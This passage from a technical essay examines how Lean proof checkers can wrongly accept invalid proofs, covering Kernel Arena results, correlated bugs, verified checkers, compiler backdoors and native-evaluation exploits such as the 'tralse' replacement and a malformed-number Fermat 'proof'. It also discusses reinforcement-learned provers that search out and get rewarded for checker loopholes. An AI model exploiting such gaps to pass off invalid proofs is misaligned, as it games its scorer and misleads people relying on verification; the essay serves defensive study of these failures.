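Each test is an export file. Of the 277 tests, 150 contain valid proofs, 97 contain something that a checker must reject, and 30 are the corner cases with no expected outcome. Nine of the valid files are large libraries or proofs, such as Mathlib. Another 141 tests form a tutorial that introduces the features of Lean's logic one at a time, so that someone writing a new checker can work through them in order. Another 46 measure speed, and most of the rest target a particular fault. Breitner also entered a deliberately simple checker called mini and offered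 a drink to anyone who found a hole in it, because each hole would point to a missing test.

A checker can accept a file, reject it or decline it. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-decline"*, checkers exit with code 1 to reject a file and code 2 to decline it. The Arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declines. It ranks checkers first by how many invalid files they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by the time they take on Mathlib.

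These are the results for some of the entries on 28 November:

| Entry | Invalid files: rejected / accepted / declined | Valid files: accepted / rejected / declined | Time on Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean (Rust) | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 1.1 min |
| nanoda (Rust) | 97 / 0 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 16.0 min |
| official (C++) | 97 / 0 / 0 | 150 / 0 / 0 | 33.7 min |
| kiota (Rust) | 95 / 0 / 2 | 147 / 0 / 3 | 36.8 min |
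| evmlean (Solidity) | 86 / 0 / 11 | 106 / 0 / 44 | no verdict |
| lean4lean (Lean) | 97 / 0 / 0 | 143 / 7 / 0 | 40.3 min |
| vow-lean-kernel (Vow) | 84 / 2 / 11 | 116 / 1 / 33 | no verdict |
| rpylean (Python) | 93 / 4 / 0 | 148 / 0 / 2 | 1.6 min |

The times are *virtual CPU time*, which the Arena calculates by counting the instructions a program executes and assuming six billion per second. This makes the figures comparable across machines but doesn't account for threads running in parallel, so nanoda, which uses four threads, can finish sooner than its listed time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* warns against comparing results from different rounds because the checkers, the tests and the version of Lean all change.

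Only the second number in the column for invalid files counts soundness failures. Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one invalid file. Another two, lean4lean and a checker written in COBOL, wrongly reject valid files but accept no invalid ones. The remaining 25 have no wrong verdicts, but some decline many files, and a program that declined every file would also have no wrong verdicts.

The valid file navier-stokes-euler takes up 1.5 GB. Of the 36 checker entries, 27 accepted it, eight gave no verdict and one, lean4lean, rejected it. Since lean4lean wrongly rejects six other valid files, its rejection is weak evidence against the proof. A checker's speed isn't evidence that it is correct. Rpylean checks Mathlib about 20 times faster than the official kernel but accepts four invalid files, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "rpylean"*.

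According to nanoda's page in the Lean Kernel Arena, the setup can't distinguish a rejection by nanoda from other kinds of failure. It reports them all as rejections, so any failure on an invalid file would count as a correct result in nanoda's score. The Arena also gives nanoda 16 times its normal stack memory because some tests need it, so someone who runs the standard version may see failures that don't occur in the Arena.

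A perfect score mostly means a checker avoids mistakes somebody has already thought of. In February, Breitner reported that the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean could each pass every test, though not all with the same version of Lean. The official kernel already contained the phantom-parameter bug at the time. The Arena now has a test for this bug, and one entry, metalean-fast, still accepts the test file.

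### Is a second checker worth a factor of a thousand?

Suppose a checker accepts a given bad proof with probability p. If a second checker is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both accept it with probability p². If p is 1/1,000, p² is one in a million.

Now suppose that some failures have a common cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in a guide that both programmers misread. Let c be the probability that a common cause makes both checkers accept the proof. Otherwise, each accepts it independently with probability q. Then:

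```
p             =  c + (1 − c) q
P(both accept) =  c + (1 − c) q²
```

If a tenth of each checker's failures have a common cause, c is 1/10,000 and q is about 0.0009. The probability that both accept is about 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or one in 9,900. The second checker has reduced the risk by a factor of ten, not a thousand. A third checker exposed to the same common cause barely helps:

| Checkers | All failures independent | One failure in ten has a common cause |
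|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

So even a small share of common failures soon dominates, and it is worth asking how large that share is in practice.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this for ordinary software in an experiment they published in 1986. They gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine the same specification for a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

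Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same awkward inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that people can't simply assume that separately written programs fail independently.

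The Arena's results have a similar pattern. Nine entries accept invalid files, 29 times in all. If those errors were spread at random over the 97 invalid files, they would affect about 25 different files, but they affect only 14. Six of the nine entries accept the same file, which concerns the recursor rules of a nested type. Ten of the 14 files concern inductive types or their recursors, the part of the kernel that Lean's developers had already found hardest.

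This comparison is rough because the nine include unfinished programs and closely related ones, and because people chose tests likely to expose faults. The clustering could be much weaker among mature, unrelated checkers. Still, programmers who all find the same part of the logic difficult are likely to make mistakes in similar places.

### When something searches for the overlap

Knight and Leveson used random inputs, and the calculation with p also assumes that the bad proof turns up by chance. That is a reasonable assumption for accidental mistakes, but a poor one when a model makes many attempts and keeps whatever passes.

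Even random attempts will probably succeed if there are enough of them. With two independent checkers and p² equal to one in a million, a million different bad proofs have a 63% chance of including at least one that both accept. With the common cause from the table, about 10,000 bad proofs are enough to reach the same chance.

A capable model can also direct its search by reading the checkers' source code, running them and adjusting its next attempt. The protection from using several checkers then depends on whether any file exists that they all wrongly accept, and how much work it takes to find one. Two checkers could both reject every bad proof that anyone has ever written by accident and still both accept some other invalid file.

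A second checker makes a working exploit harder to find. An attacker who knows one bug in each program can't just put both exploits in one file, because each checker has to accept every declaration in it. Nanoda would normally reject the exploit for the official kernel, and the official kernel would normally reject the one for nanoda. The attacker needs an invalid step that both programs accept. Kumar's Collatz file had one, even though the bugs behind it were unrelated.

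A user can keep some of the benefit by not letting the model run one of the checkers while it searches for a proof. If the model has run only the official kernel, it cannot have adapted its proof to nanoda's particular faults, except any that were covered in its training data. A checker written after the proof is better still, and export files make this possible because anyone can keep the file and run newer checkers on it later.

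### What makes checkers more independent

Using a different programming language helps least. It protects against faults in a compiler or a standard library, but a port carries over the logic of the original, including any mistakes, as Lean4Lean did. In the Arena, for example, nanoclo, written in Rust, accepts two invalid files, and nanoclo-fortran accepts both of those and four more. Metalean-fast accepts the four invalid files that metalean-slow accepts, and one more.

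Using checkers by different authors helps more, if neither checker started from the other's code. Shared code isn't always visible, but results on the 30 corner cases can suggest it, because a checker is allowed to accept or reject them. Nanobruijn gives the same results as nanoda on all 30, as expected of a copy. Nano-lean and gruszka, the two fastest entries, also agree with each other on all 30, and they differ from the official kernel on 11. They may share code, or their authors may have chosen the same more permissive approach. Either way, there is less reason to count nano-lean and gruszka as two independent checks than nano-lean and the official kernel.

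A checker that uses different algorithms from the official kernel can avoid a whole class of bugs. For example, a checker that never creates temporary free variables can't leave one in a finished declaration. The bookkeeping it needs instead can have its own bugs, but those are less likely to match the official kernel's.

The specification is the hardest thing to vary between checkers. They are supposed to implement the same logic, and their authors piece it together from the same few sources, so an error in one source can spread to many programs. The Arena adds to the pressure on checkers to agree. That pressure is useful when it removes bugs, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence that the shared answer is right.

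AI-written checkers are probably less independent of one another than their number suggests. Agents built on the same model have the same training data, which probably includes the public code of the official kernel and nanoda. They can also run the Arena's tests and revise their code until everything passes, so the checkers' scores partly measure how well they fit those tests. But agents can also write a checker from the typing rules alone, with no access to existing code. Anyone with a modest budget could repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment with such checkers, using invalid files that none of the agents had seen.

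## Checkers that are themselves proved correct

Separately written checkers can share a mistake, and nobody can test a checker on every possible file. But a checker is a program, and people have used proof assistants for decades to prove theorems about programs. A *verified checker* comes with a machine-checked proof about its correctness.

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem about a checker usually has the following shape. Here `env` is the environment of declarations accepted so far, and `d` is the next one:

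```
If    everything in env follows the written rules
and   the program accepts d,
then  d follows the written rules too.
```

The environment starts empty, so applying the theorem once per declaration covers a whole file. Unlike a test suite, the theorem covers every possible file, including one a model finds by searching for weaknesses.

The proof goes through the program's code case by case. To infer the type of an application `f a`, for example, a checker does roughly this:

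1. It infers a type for f and computes until that type has the form `∀ x : A, B`.
2. It infers a type A' for a.
3. It compares A with A' and rejects the term if they differ.
4. It returns B, with a in place of x.

To prove this code correct, we assume that the checker handles the smaller terms f and a correctly. Then f has type `∀ x : A, B`, and a has type A'. If the comparison in step 3 is also correct, passing it means that A and A' are definitionally equal, so a has type A by the conversion rule. Both conditions of the application rule now hold, so `f a` has the type that step 4 returns.

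If the programmer had left out step 3, the proof would fail here, because nothing would show that a has type A. Verification would have exposed the Collatz bug in the same way. The kernel accepted `Box E junk` without checking `junk`, so anyone trying to prove that code correct would have had to show that `junk` is a `Bool`, and would have found no line that establishes it.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes another such gap, which the official kernel and nanoda shared. Before a kernel extracts a field from a value, it must check whether the value is a proof, since proofs mustn't yield data. In some cases the kernel couldn't tell, and it treated the value as ordinary data instead of rejecting the term. A correctness proof would have had to justify that choice, and no justification existed. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean didn't have this bug.

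The theorem guarantees only that any proof the checker accepts is valid. A program that rejected every file would satisfy it, so people still need tests to show that a verified checker accepts ordinary proofs. For Lean, no checker can accept every valid proof and reject every invalid one, because no program can decide definitional equality under the written rules.

The theorem also does not show that the rules are consistent. If they allowed a proof of `False`, a verified checker could accept that proof and still satisfy the theorem. Showing that a checker never accepts a proof of `False` requires both its correctness theorem and a consistency result, such as Carneiro's translation into set theory.

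### Lean4Lean

In a 2024 thread in Lean's Zulip Chat Archive, a user asked whether Lean 4 was itself verified, and Carneiro pointed to Lean4Lean as the most relevant project. Lean4Lean consists of an executable checker, a formal version of the typing rules, and proofs that connect the two. All three can be written in Lean because Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant.

Connecting the checker to the formal rules takes work because they use different kinds of terms. The checker stores large numbers in binary, creates temporary free variables and keeps hashes for quick comparison, while the rules use only the six basic kinds of term. Carneiro therefore defines when a term in the checker represents an abstract term in the rules. In outline, the theorem about type inference is that if the checker infers type T for a term e, the abstract version of e has the abstract version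 of T as its type under the rules.

Carneiro reports a proof of correctness for parts of the kernel, but gaps in his formal rules limit what he can prove about the rest. Nobody can prove the code for inductive types correct until the rules include the conditions for those types, and any result that uses a conjecture such as unique typing depends on that conjecture being true. Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* describes the checker as written in "(mostly) pure Lean 4", and proofs in Lean can only assume that code in other languages behaves as described.

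The missing conditions for inductive types matter most in practice. The phantom-parameter bug, which Lean4Lean shared with the official kernel, was in code that no proof covered.

The bug with the stored equalities shows why verifying only the comparison function isn't enough. The equalities that the official kernel read off its groups were correct under the written rules, so a proof about the comparison function alone could have shown that the grouping was sound. The problem came from the code that built recursors, which relied on getting the same answer twice. A proof about that code would have had to justify this assumption.

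Verification has already exposed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed. Carneiro reports that Lean4Lean is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. In Lean Kernel Arena's measurements from late November 2026, it was 20% slower on Mathlib but 79 times slower on a small test in which an argument turns out to be irrelevant. It also wrongly rejects seven valid files, five of which are speed tests. The slowness and wrong rejections don't contradict its correctness proofs, which concern what it accepts.

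### con-leche and con-ron

Lean now comes with two more checkers: con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust. In the December 2026 manual, Lean's developers call both "verified kernels" but Lean4Lean only "partially verified". The manual describes Lean4Lean and nanoda as independently developed but doesn't say this about con-leche and con-ron, which suggests that Lean's own developers or people close to them developed these two.

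The manual omits the authors' names, the theorem and its assumptions, and how much of the code and proof an AI system wrote. Readers need those details to judge how much assurance the word "verified" gives. For example, a theorem that excluded inductive types would not cover the part of the kernel where most recent bugs have been. For con-ron, the theorem also needs a mathematical description of what the Rust code does, and an error in that description could make the theorem false of the program even though it is true of the description.

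Their behaviour on test files is public. In Lean Kernel Arena's results, neither checker accepts an invalid file or rejects a valid one. Each accepts 144 of the 150 valid files, rejects 94 of the 97 invalid ones and declines the other nine:

| Declined files | Number |
|---|---|
| Definitions marked `unsafe` or `partial`, which the invalid files use to try to prove `False` | 2 |
| Terms that use `let`, which gives a value a local name | 2 |
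| Files whose entries have gaps in their numbering or come out of order | 2 |
| A test of proof irrelevance inside a function | 1 |
| A malformed inductive type | 1 |
| The large library file cedar | 1 |

Declining a file is safe, but a user whose proof depends on one of these features has to use another checker.

Verification hasn't made these checkers slow. On Mathlib, con-leche takes 17 minutes of virtual CPU time and con-ron takes less than ten, while the official kernel takes nearly 34.

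Con-leche and con-ron probably share a design. They give the same verdict on all 30 of the Arena's corner cases, as does con-agua, a similarly named checker written in assembly language. Con-leche and the official kernel give opposite verdicts on ten of those cases, so con-leche probably isn't a straightforward port of the official code. Running con-ron after con-leche may add little protection against a mistake in their shared design, but it does protect against faults in the software that compiles and runs Lean programs.

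### MetaRocq and Candle

Other proof assistants had verified checkers first. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues published a type checker for Rocq's core logic, with a proof in Rocq that it accepts only what the rules allow. The project, now called MetaRocq, later also proved that the checker accepts everything the rules allow. This second proof is possible because a program should be able to decide definitional equality in Rocq, unlike in Lean.

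The proof assumes that every computation on a well-typed term eventually ends. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem nobody can prove it in Rocq without adding assumptions. Sozeau and colleagues describe the result as a move from trusted code to trusted theory. The 2020 checker also left out modules and assumed that the guard checker had certain properties, and the proof doesn't cover the fast conversion machines. All three parts have had bugs in Rocq's real kernel.

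Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, has a simpler logic, and its proof goes further. Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented it in 2022. It runs on CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler is proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source program should. Candle's proof shows that every fact its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. It covers the logic, the kernel, the compiler and the interactive program where users type commands.

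HOL Light users can run arbitrary code in the same process as the kernel, much as Lean users can with metaprograms. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore had to prove that no such code can create a theorem except through the kernel's functions. Milner's design had relied on ML's type checker for this guarantee, and Candle's proof also covers how the guarantee is implemented. Proving a comparable result for Lean would take much more work, because Lean has a more complicated logic and a larger kernel.

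### Which checker checks the correctness proof?

*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, says that having one computer check another's work "sounds worryingly circular". A verified checker such as con-leche seems even more circular. If the official kernel accepted the proof that con-leche is correct, a bug in that kernel could have let a false correctness theorem through.

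A bug in the official kernel can cause harm here only if con-leche has a soundness bug and its correctness proof contains an invalid step that the official kernel accepted. An honest author is unlikely to hit an obscure kernel bug by chance at exactly the step where the proof would otherwise fail. The correctness proof is also a single file, which people can re-check for years with newer checkers. With a verified checker, users therefore rely on the older checkers having been right about one fixed file, instead of relying on an unverified checker to be right about every new file.

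The Arena's test suite includes a 669 MB file called con-leche, apparently an export of the con-leche checker's own development. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept it, including the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean. Two reject it, but both also wrongly reject other valid files. Con-leche itself accepts the file in under a minute and a half, but this is little evidence that it is correct, because a checker that accepted everything would also accept its own correctness proof.

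The argument from chance is weaker if a model wrote the correctness proof by making many attempts and keeping what passed. Such a proof needs the same precautions as any other AI-written proof, and several unrelated checkers should accept it before people rely on it.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) lists three ways to handle the circularity: recheck the proof with an independent verifier, prove the kernel correct in a further theory, or keep the kernel small enough for people to check. Each replaces one thing the user must trust with another, and the user can combine them.

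Proving that a checker for the whole of Lean's logic never accepts a proof of `False` would amount to proving that the logic is consistent. If the logic is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving this within the logic itself. Such a proof therefore has to add an assumption, cover only part of the logic, or use a stronger system.

Moving the proof to another proof assistant helps with bugs, though it doesn't remove this limit. Abrahamsson and colleagues proved Candle correct in HOL4, a different member of the HOL family. Anyone who doubts HOL4's kernel can ask for the proof in another system. Someone could also verify a Lean checker in Isabelle or Rocq, so that a bug in Lean's kernel couldn't affect the proof.

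If Lean is consistent, every Π₁ statement it proves is true. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number passes this test", where the test is one that a computer can run. If Lean proved such a statement and some number failed the test, Lean could also prove the failure by running the test, and the two proofs would contradict each other.

"This program never accepts a proof of `False`" is a Π₁ statement, because a number can encode a file and a length of time to run the program. Suppose someone proves it in Lean with an extra assumption, and a file later turns up that makes the program accept `False`. Then at least one of the following holds:

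- Lean's logic together with the extra assumption is inconsistent.
- The checkers that accepted the correctness proof were wrong.
- The program that ran isn't the program that the theorem describes.

### "Trusting trust"

The computer scientist Ken Thompson explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a running program can differ from its source code without leaving a trace in that source. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* borrows the title. Thompson's attack works on any compiler that people use to compile its own next version:

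1. An attacker changes the compiler's source so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker adds a second change, so that the compiler inserts both changes whenever it compiles a compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the resulting compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source.

The source is now clean, but the installed compiler isn't. When someone uses it to compile the clean source, it puts both changes back.

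Lean is exposed to the same kind of attack because most of Lean is written in Lean and each version compiles the next. A compromised compiler could detect when it is compiling con-leche and produce a program that accepts a particular false theorem, even though the proof about con-leche's source would still be valid. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but an ordinary compiler bug can also make the program behave differently from its source.

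David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the build process is repeatable, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit, and any mismatch needs an explanation. A match means the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same hidden change.

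A verified compiler guards against ordinary compiler bugs. The CakeML developers also ran their compiler on its own source inside HOL4, where each step of the computation is a theorem, so they didn't have to trust an existing compiler to produce the machine code. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has a proof in Rocq that the assembly code it generates preserves the meaning of the C program. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported CompCert to Lean in six weeks. Lean's compiler produces C code, so a verified C compiler could cover the step from C to assembly, but not the step from Lean to C. The agents could also have mistranslated one of CompCert's theorems and then proved the wrong statement.

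### What a user still has to trust

A proof about a program concerns a mathematical model of that program. It applies to the real program only if the model covers everything the real program can do. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* points out that this condition is a claim about the physical world, not a theorem of arithmetic.

A recent example is a bug in Lean's *runtime*, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. It stored this count in 32 bits, enough for about 4.3 billion values. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported that a specially made input could push the count past its limit, making it wrap around and corrupt the object's state. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could make the official kernel use memory it had already freed, and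 an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`. OpenAI's internal models found the bug. Lean 4.34.0 fixes it by never freeing an object whose count overflows.

A proof about a checker's Lean source wouldn't have revealed this fault, because values in Lean's logic have no memory addresses or reference counts. Con-leche is a Lean program, so it also relies on Lean's runtime. According to the Lean Language Reference, the fault didn't affect kernels built on other runtimes. The same release requires version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, the library Lean uses for large numbers, because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

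| What the user trusts | How it could fail | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | They are inconsistent | A consistency proof under assumptions from set theory |
| Statement of the correctness theorem | It covers less than readers think | People can read it, since it is far shorter than its proof |
| Checkers that accepted the correctness proof | They share a soundness bug | Re-checking, or a proof in another system |
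| Compiler | The machine code doesn't match the source | A verified compiler, or a second compiler |
| Runtime and arithmetic library | They corrupt memory or calculate wrongly | A checker built on different ones |
| Parser and printer | The user reads a different statement from the one checked | A proof that covers them, or a second parser |
| Operating system and hardware | They change a value during the check | Repeating the check on a different machine |

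## Ways a bad proof can pass without a kernel bug

A correct kernel protects a user only if it receives the claimed theorem and a complete proof. A Lean file can look checked even though the proof is missing, the proof depends on an assumption that someone added, or the theorem entered Lean's environment without going through the kernel. Lean's reference manual describes a series of checks, each of which catches problems that the previous one misses.

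| What went wrong | First check that catches it |
|---|---|
| A gap in the theorem's own proof | The editor's check marks, or warnings from the build |
| A gap in a lemma that the theorem uses | Axiom report |
| An added axiom, including one from native evaluation | Axiom report |
| A theorem that skipped the kernel | Replay of the stored proofs |
| A malformed object in memory or in a stored file | Export to text, followed by a check in a separate process |

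### Gaps and added axioms

The check marks beside a theorem mean that the kernel accepted a proof based on whatever the file and its imports provide. If an imported lemma ends in `sorry`, a theorem that uses the lemma still gets its check marks. The axiom report shows this gap by listing `sorryAx`. Some evaluation programs search the source text for the word "sorry" instead, but this test is weaker because a tactic can insert `sorryAx` without either word appearing in the file.

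An author can also write `axiom h : P` and then prove P by citing h. The axiom report lists h, but a person still has to decide whether to accept it. A published theorem that nobody has formalized can be a reasonable axiom if its formal statement is correct.

The files that pose test problems can themselves introduce unproved assumptions. A problem file usually states a theorem and puts `sorry` where the proof should go. This adds the statement to the environment, so later code can cite it as if it had been proved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which records a statement without letting later code use it. The paper's automated checker also reported 199 unsound axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems.

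### Theorems that skip the kernel

Metaprograms can add a theorem to the environment without the kernel checking it. Lean's debugging option `debug.skipKernelTC` turns off the kernel's type check, and some low-level functions can insert a theorem directly. The axiom report may still look clean, because an invalid proof doesn't need to mention any axioms.

Replay catches both tricks, as well as accidental faults in Lean itself, such as mistakes in how Lean tracks declarations when it checks several proofs in parallel. Users can save time by telling the replay tool to assume that some modules are correct, but then it won't find a bad theorem in those modules.

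A more basic limitation of replay is that building a Lean file runs the code in it. Hostile code could tamper with the user's computer, including the tools meant to check the proof later. Lean's developers warn that no later check can be trusted after that, so comparator builds untrusted files in a sandbox.

### A number that isn't a number

Lean saves its results in files that copy the layout of objects in the computer's memory. It can load these files quickly because it doesn't check that each object is well formed. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) showed how the missing check could allow a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem.

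The file used an unsafe conversion to create an object that Lean treated as a natural number, although no combination of `zero` and `succ` could produce it. The kernel compares large numbers with fast built-in routines, which assume their inputs are valid natural numbers. Given this object and an ordinary natural number M, the routines returned false for both "the object is less than or equal to M" and "M is less than the object". One of those relations holds between any two natural numbers, so the file had a contradiction. Its axiom report listed only one of the three standard axioms.

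Replay and SafeVerify, a community tool that compares a submitted proof with a trusted problem file, accepted the proof. They read Lean's stored files, which preserved the malformed object. Comparator first exports everything to text, and the export wrote the object as the ordinary number 4,294,967,296. The proof no longer worked with that number, so Comparator rejected it.

People in the discussion disagreed about whether this was a kernel bug. SafeVerify's developer, who posts as GasStationManager, thought a kernel with built-in arithmetic should make that arithmetic robust. Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, said the focus on numbers was misleading. The kernel assumes that every object was built in the normal way, and it can't check every memory address it follows. Someone could probably craft a stored file that broke this assumption in a different way, so he thought the only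 consistent defence was not to load such files.

Böving's argument seems stronger. GasStationManager updated SafeVerify within six hours to detect the unsafe definition, but the update blocks only one route, and the stored files are still trusted input. Hanson pointed out that someone could in principle have used the trick to claim bounties on a website that pays for proofs. At the time, the site used play money because its developer wasn't yet confident that it was robust, so the practical stakes were low.

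### Native evaluation

Native evaluation adds an assumption for a legitimate reason. Many proofs include a long calculation, and the kernel calculates slowly because it rewrites terms according to the rules of the logic. Suppose an author wants to prove that 1,000,003 is prime:

1. The author writes a program `check` that tries possible divisors of n and returns `true` if it finds none.
2. The author proves that n is prime whenever `check n = true`. The kernel checks this proof in the usual way.
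3. The author now needs a proof of `check 1000003 = true`. Ordinarily the kernel would unfold `check` and calculate until it reached `true`. With native evaluation, Lean compiles `check` and runs it outside the kernel.
4. If the program returns `true`, Lean adds `check 1000003 = true` as an axiom.
5. The kernel combines the axiom with the theorem from step 2 and accepts that 1,000,003 is prime.

The kernel has checked everything except the axiom, which is true only if the compiled program gives the same answer as the definition in Lean's logic. A compiler bug or a faulty replacement for the definition could make the two answers differ. Lean lets a library use different code for a definition when a program runs, and doesn't check that the replacement agrees with the original. Such replacements are often necessary. For example, defining addition by repeated use of `succ` is convenient for proofs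 but far too slow in practice, so compiled programs call a big-number library instead.

Hanson gives about the shortest possible example of a bad replacement:

```
@[implemented_by false]
def tralse : Bool := true
```

In Lean's logic, `tralse` is `true`, and the kernel can confirm this. But its compiled code returns `false`, so native evaluation "proves" that `tralse` equals `false`. Together these give `true = false`, from which any statement follows.

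The tactic `native_decide` uses native evaluation directly. Other tactics use it internally, including `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers. Lean's developers consider these internal uses generally trustworthy because they rely on fixed, vetted code. Direct use is riskier because the trusted base then includes every replacement in every library that the calculation uses.

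Up to Lean version 4.28, the axiom report listed any use of native evaluation as `Lean.trustCompiler`. This showed that a theorem relied on compiled code, but not for which calculations or how many. Since version 4.29, `native_decide` and `bv_decide` have added a separate axiom, with `_native` in its name, for each calculation. Version 4.35 removed the old mechanism.

The change makes the assumptions easier to examine, though it doesn't make the compiler more reliable. Each axiom is now a specific claim, such as `check 1000003 = true`, which someone could test with unrelated software. External checkers can also take these axioms as given and check the rest of the proof, which the old mechanism didn't allow.

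### Fermat's Last Theorem from a string

In September 2026 Trail of Bits published a case in which the compiled code differed from the definition. This was the string fault mentioned earlier, in Lean's low-level function for extracting part of a string.

The fault appeared when a program tried to extract a one-byte piece of a non-empty string at an extremely large position. The logical definition gives the empty string, because there is nothing at that position, but the compiled function returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while native evaluation proved that it wasn't, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction. The editor showed the usual check marks for an accepted proof.

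Besides the three standard axioms, the axiom report listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, so a reader could see that the theorem, named `flt`, depended on a compiled calculation. The kernel had correctly checked a proof that used a false axiom.

All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the fault. A developer proposed a fix for the memory-safety part about 90 minutes after the report, and the Lean project adopted it within about three hours. Five days after the report, another contributor removed the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code.

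In this case the result was clearly not a real proof, because it was far too short. But the axiom report lists a false native axiom the same way as a true one. Readers can see from the report that they are trusting compiled code, and they have to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Three proofs with long calculations

Three recent papers made different choices about how much to trust compiled code.

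*Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a certain sum over eleven positive numbers arranged in a circle is never negative. Each term is one of the numbers minus the next, divided by the sum of the next two. The proof reduces the problem to about 40,000 comparisons of polynomial coefficients and tests on 606 matrices, which Lean carries out by native evaluation.

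*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (Hellwig, 2026) proves a 1996 conjecture that every extension of finite fields contains an element with two useful properties. The large calculations use 25 checking programs that return `true` or `false`. The kernel checks the proofs that a result of `true` implies the mathematical claim, but it doesn't run the programs.

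Mian and Siddique (2026) have the kernel do the whole calculation in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*. A number is *powerful* if every prime that divides it does so at least twice. For example, 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 9 = 3 × 3 are powerful. The conjecture is that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful, and the paper proves this up to 10¹⁴.

| | Vasc inequality | Morgan–Mullen | Erdős–Mollin–Walsh, up to 10¹⁴ |
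|---|---|---|---|
| What runs the large calculations | Compiled code | 25 compiled checkers | The kernel, in 3,524 pieces |
| Axioms beyond the standard three | 1,215 | 4 | 0 |
| Can an external checker repeat the calculations? | No | No | Yes, given enough time and memory |

The number of axioms is a poor measure of how much a reader has to trust. Hellwig's project uses the old mechanism, in which two general axioms cover any number of compiled calculations. The new mechanism would list each calculation separately, as it does for the Vasc inequality. Hellwig's other two axioms are published theorems, one of which settles part of the conjecture. A reader has to trust that these theorems are true and that the Lean versions state them correctly.

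AI systems wrote both formalizations that use compiled code. Hellwig checked the formal statements of the main results and of the two cited theorems, but not the rest of the Lean code. A hidden replacement in that code could have made a checker return `true` when its definition returns `false`. To rule this out, the project includes an automatic audit that confirms none of its own definitions for the 25 checkers has replacement code. The audit doesn't cover replacements in Lean's own libraries, such as those for large-number arithmetic, so they remain part of the trusted base.

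As a different safeguard, Guo and colleagues provide two Python programs that repeat the coefficient and matrix checks with exact arithmetic in a total of less than nine seconds. The programs don't use Lean's compiler, so a bug in that compiler is unlikely to affect them in the same way. They don't check the reasoning that connects the calculations to the inequality, but the kernel does.

Mian and Siddique avoid trusting the compiler, but they had to design the whole proof around the kernel's limits. They show that if three consecutive integers are all powerful, the first and last must be odd. If they were even, one of them would be divisible by 2 but not by 4, so it wouldn't be powerful. The kernel then only has to list pairs of odd powerful numbers that differ by 2. There are seven such pairs below 10¹⁴, starting with 25 and 27. The number between them, 26, is divisible by 2 only once,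 so it isn't powerful. The numbers between the other six pairs aren't powerful either.

A single kernel calculation up to 10⁸ took 12.6 seconds, but one up to 10⁹ needed so much memory that it never finished. Mian and Siddique split the range into intervals and checked each in a separate process, which kept each process below 8 GB of memory. They also rewrote standard functions such as the integer square root, because the kernel can't compute with the library's version. A shared table of intermediate results made the checks about 24 times faster. Even so, the certificates took about 46 processor-hours.

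Anyone can check the entire proof with a program that has no connection to Lean's compiler. That program would have to repeat the long calculation, though, so most readers will probably rely on the published logs. The proof also covers a much smaller range than an ordinary program had already searched by 2011. That program reached 10²², a hundred million times further, but nobody has published its code and methods in detail.

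Doing the calculation in the kernel seems the better choice when it is practical. For the project on 3×3 matrix multiplication, with its hundreds of thousands of processor-hours, it clearly isn't practical. In that case, the most useful addition is a separate program that repeats the calculation, especially if it takes as little computing as the one for the Vasc inequality.

### Why models find these routes

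Developers often train theorem-proving models by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the scoring program accepts an invalid proof, training reinforces whatever produced it, just as it would for a valid one. This can happen without any intent to cheat or any recognition that the proof is invalid.

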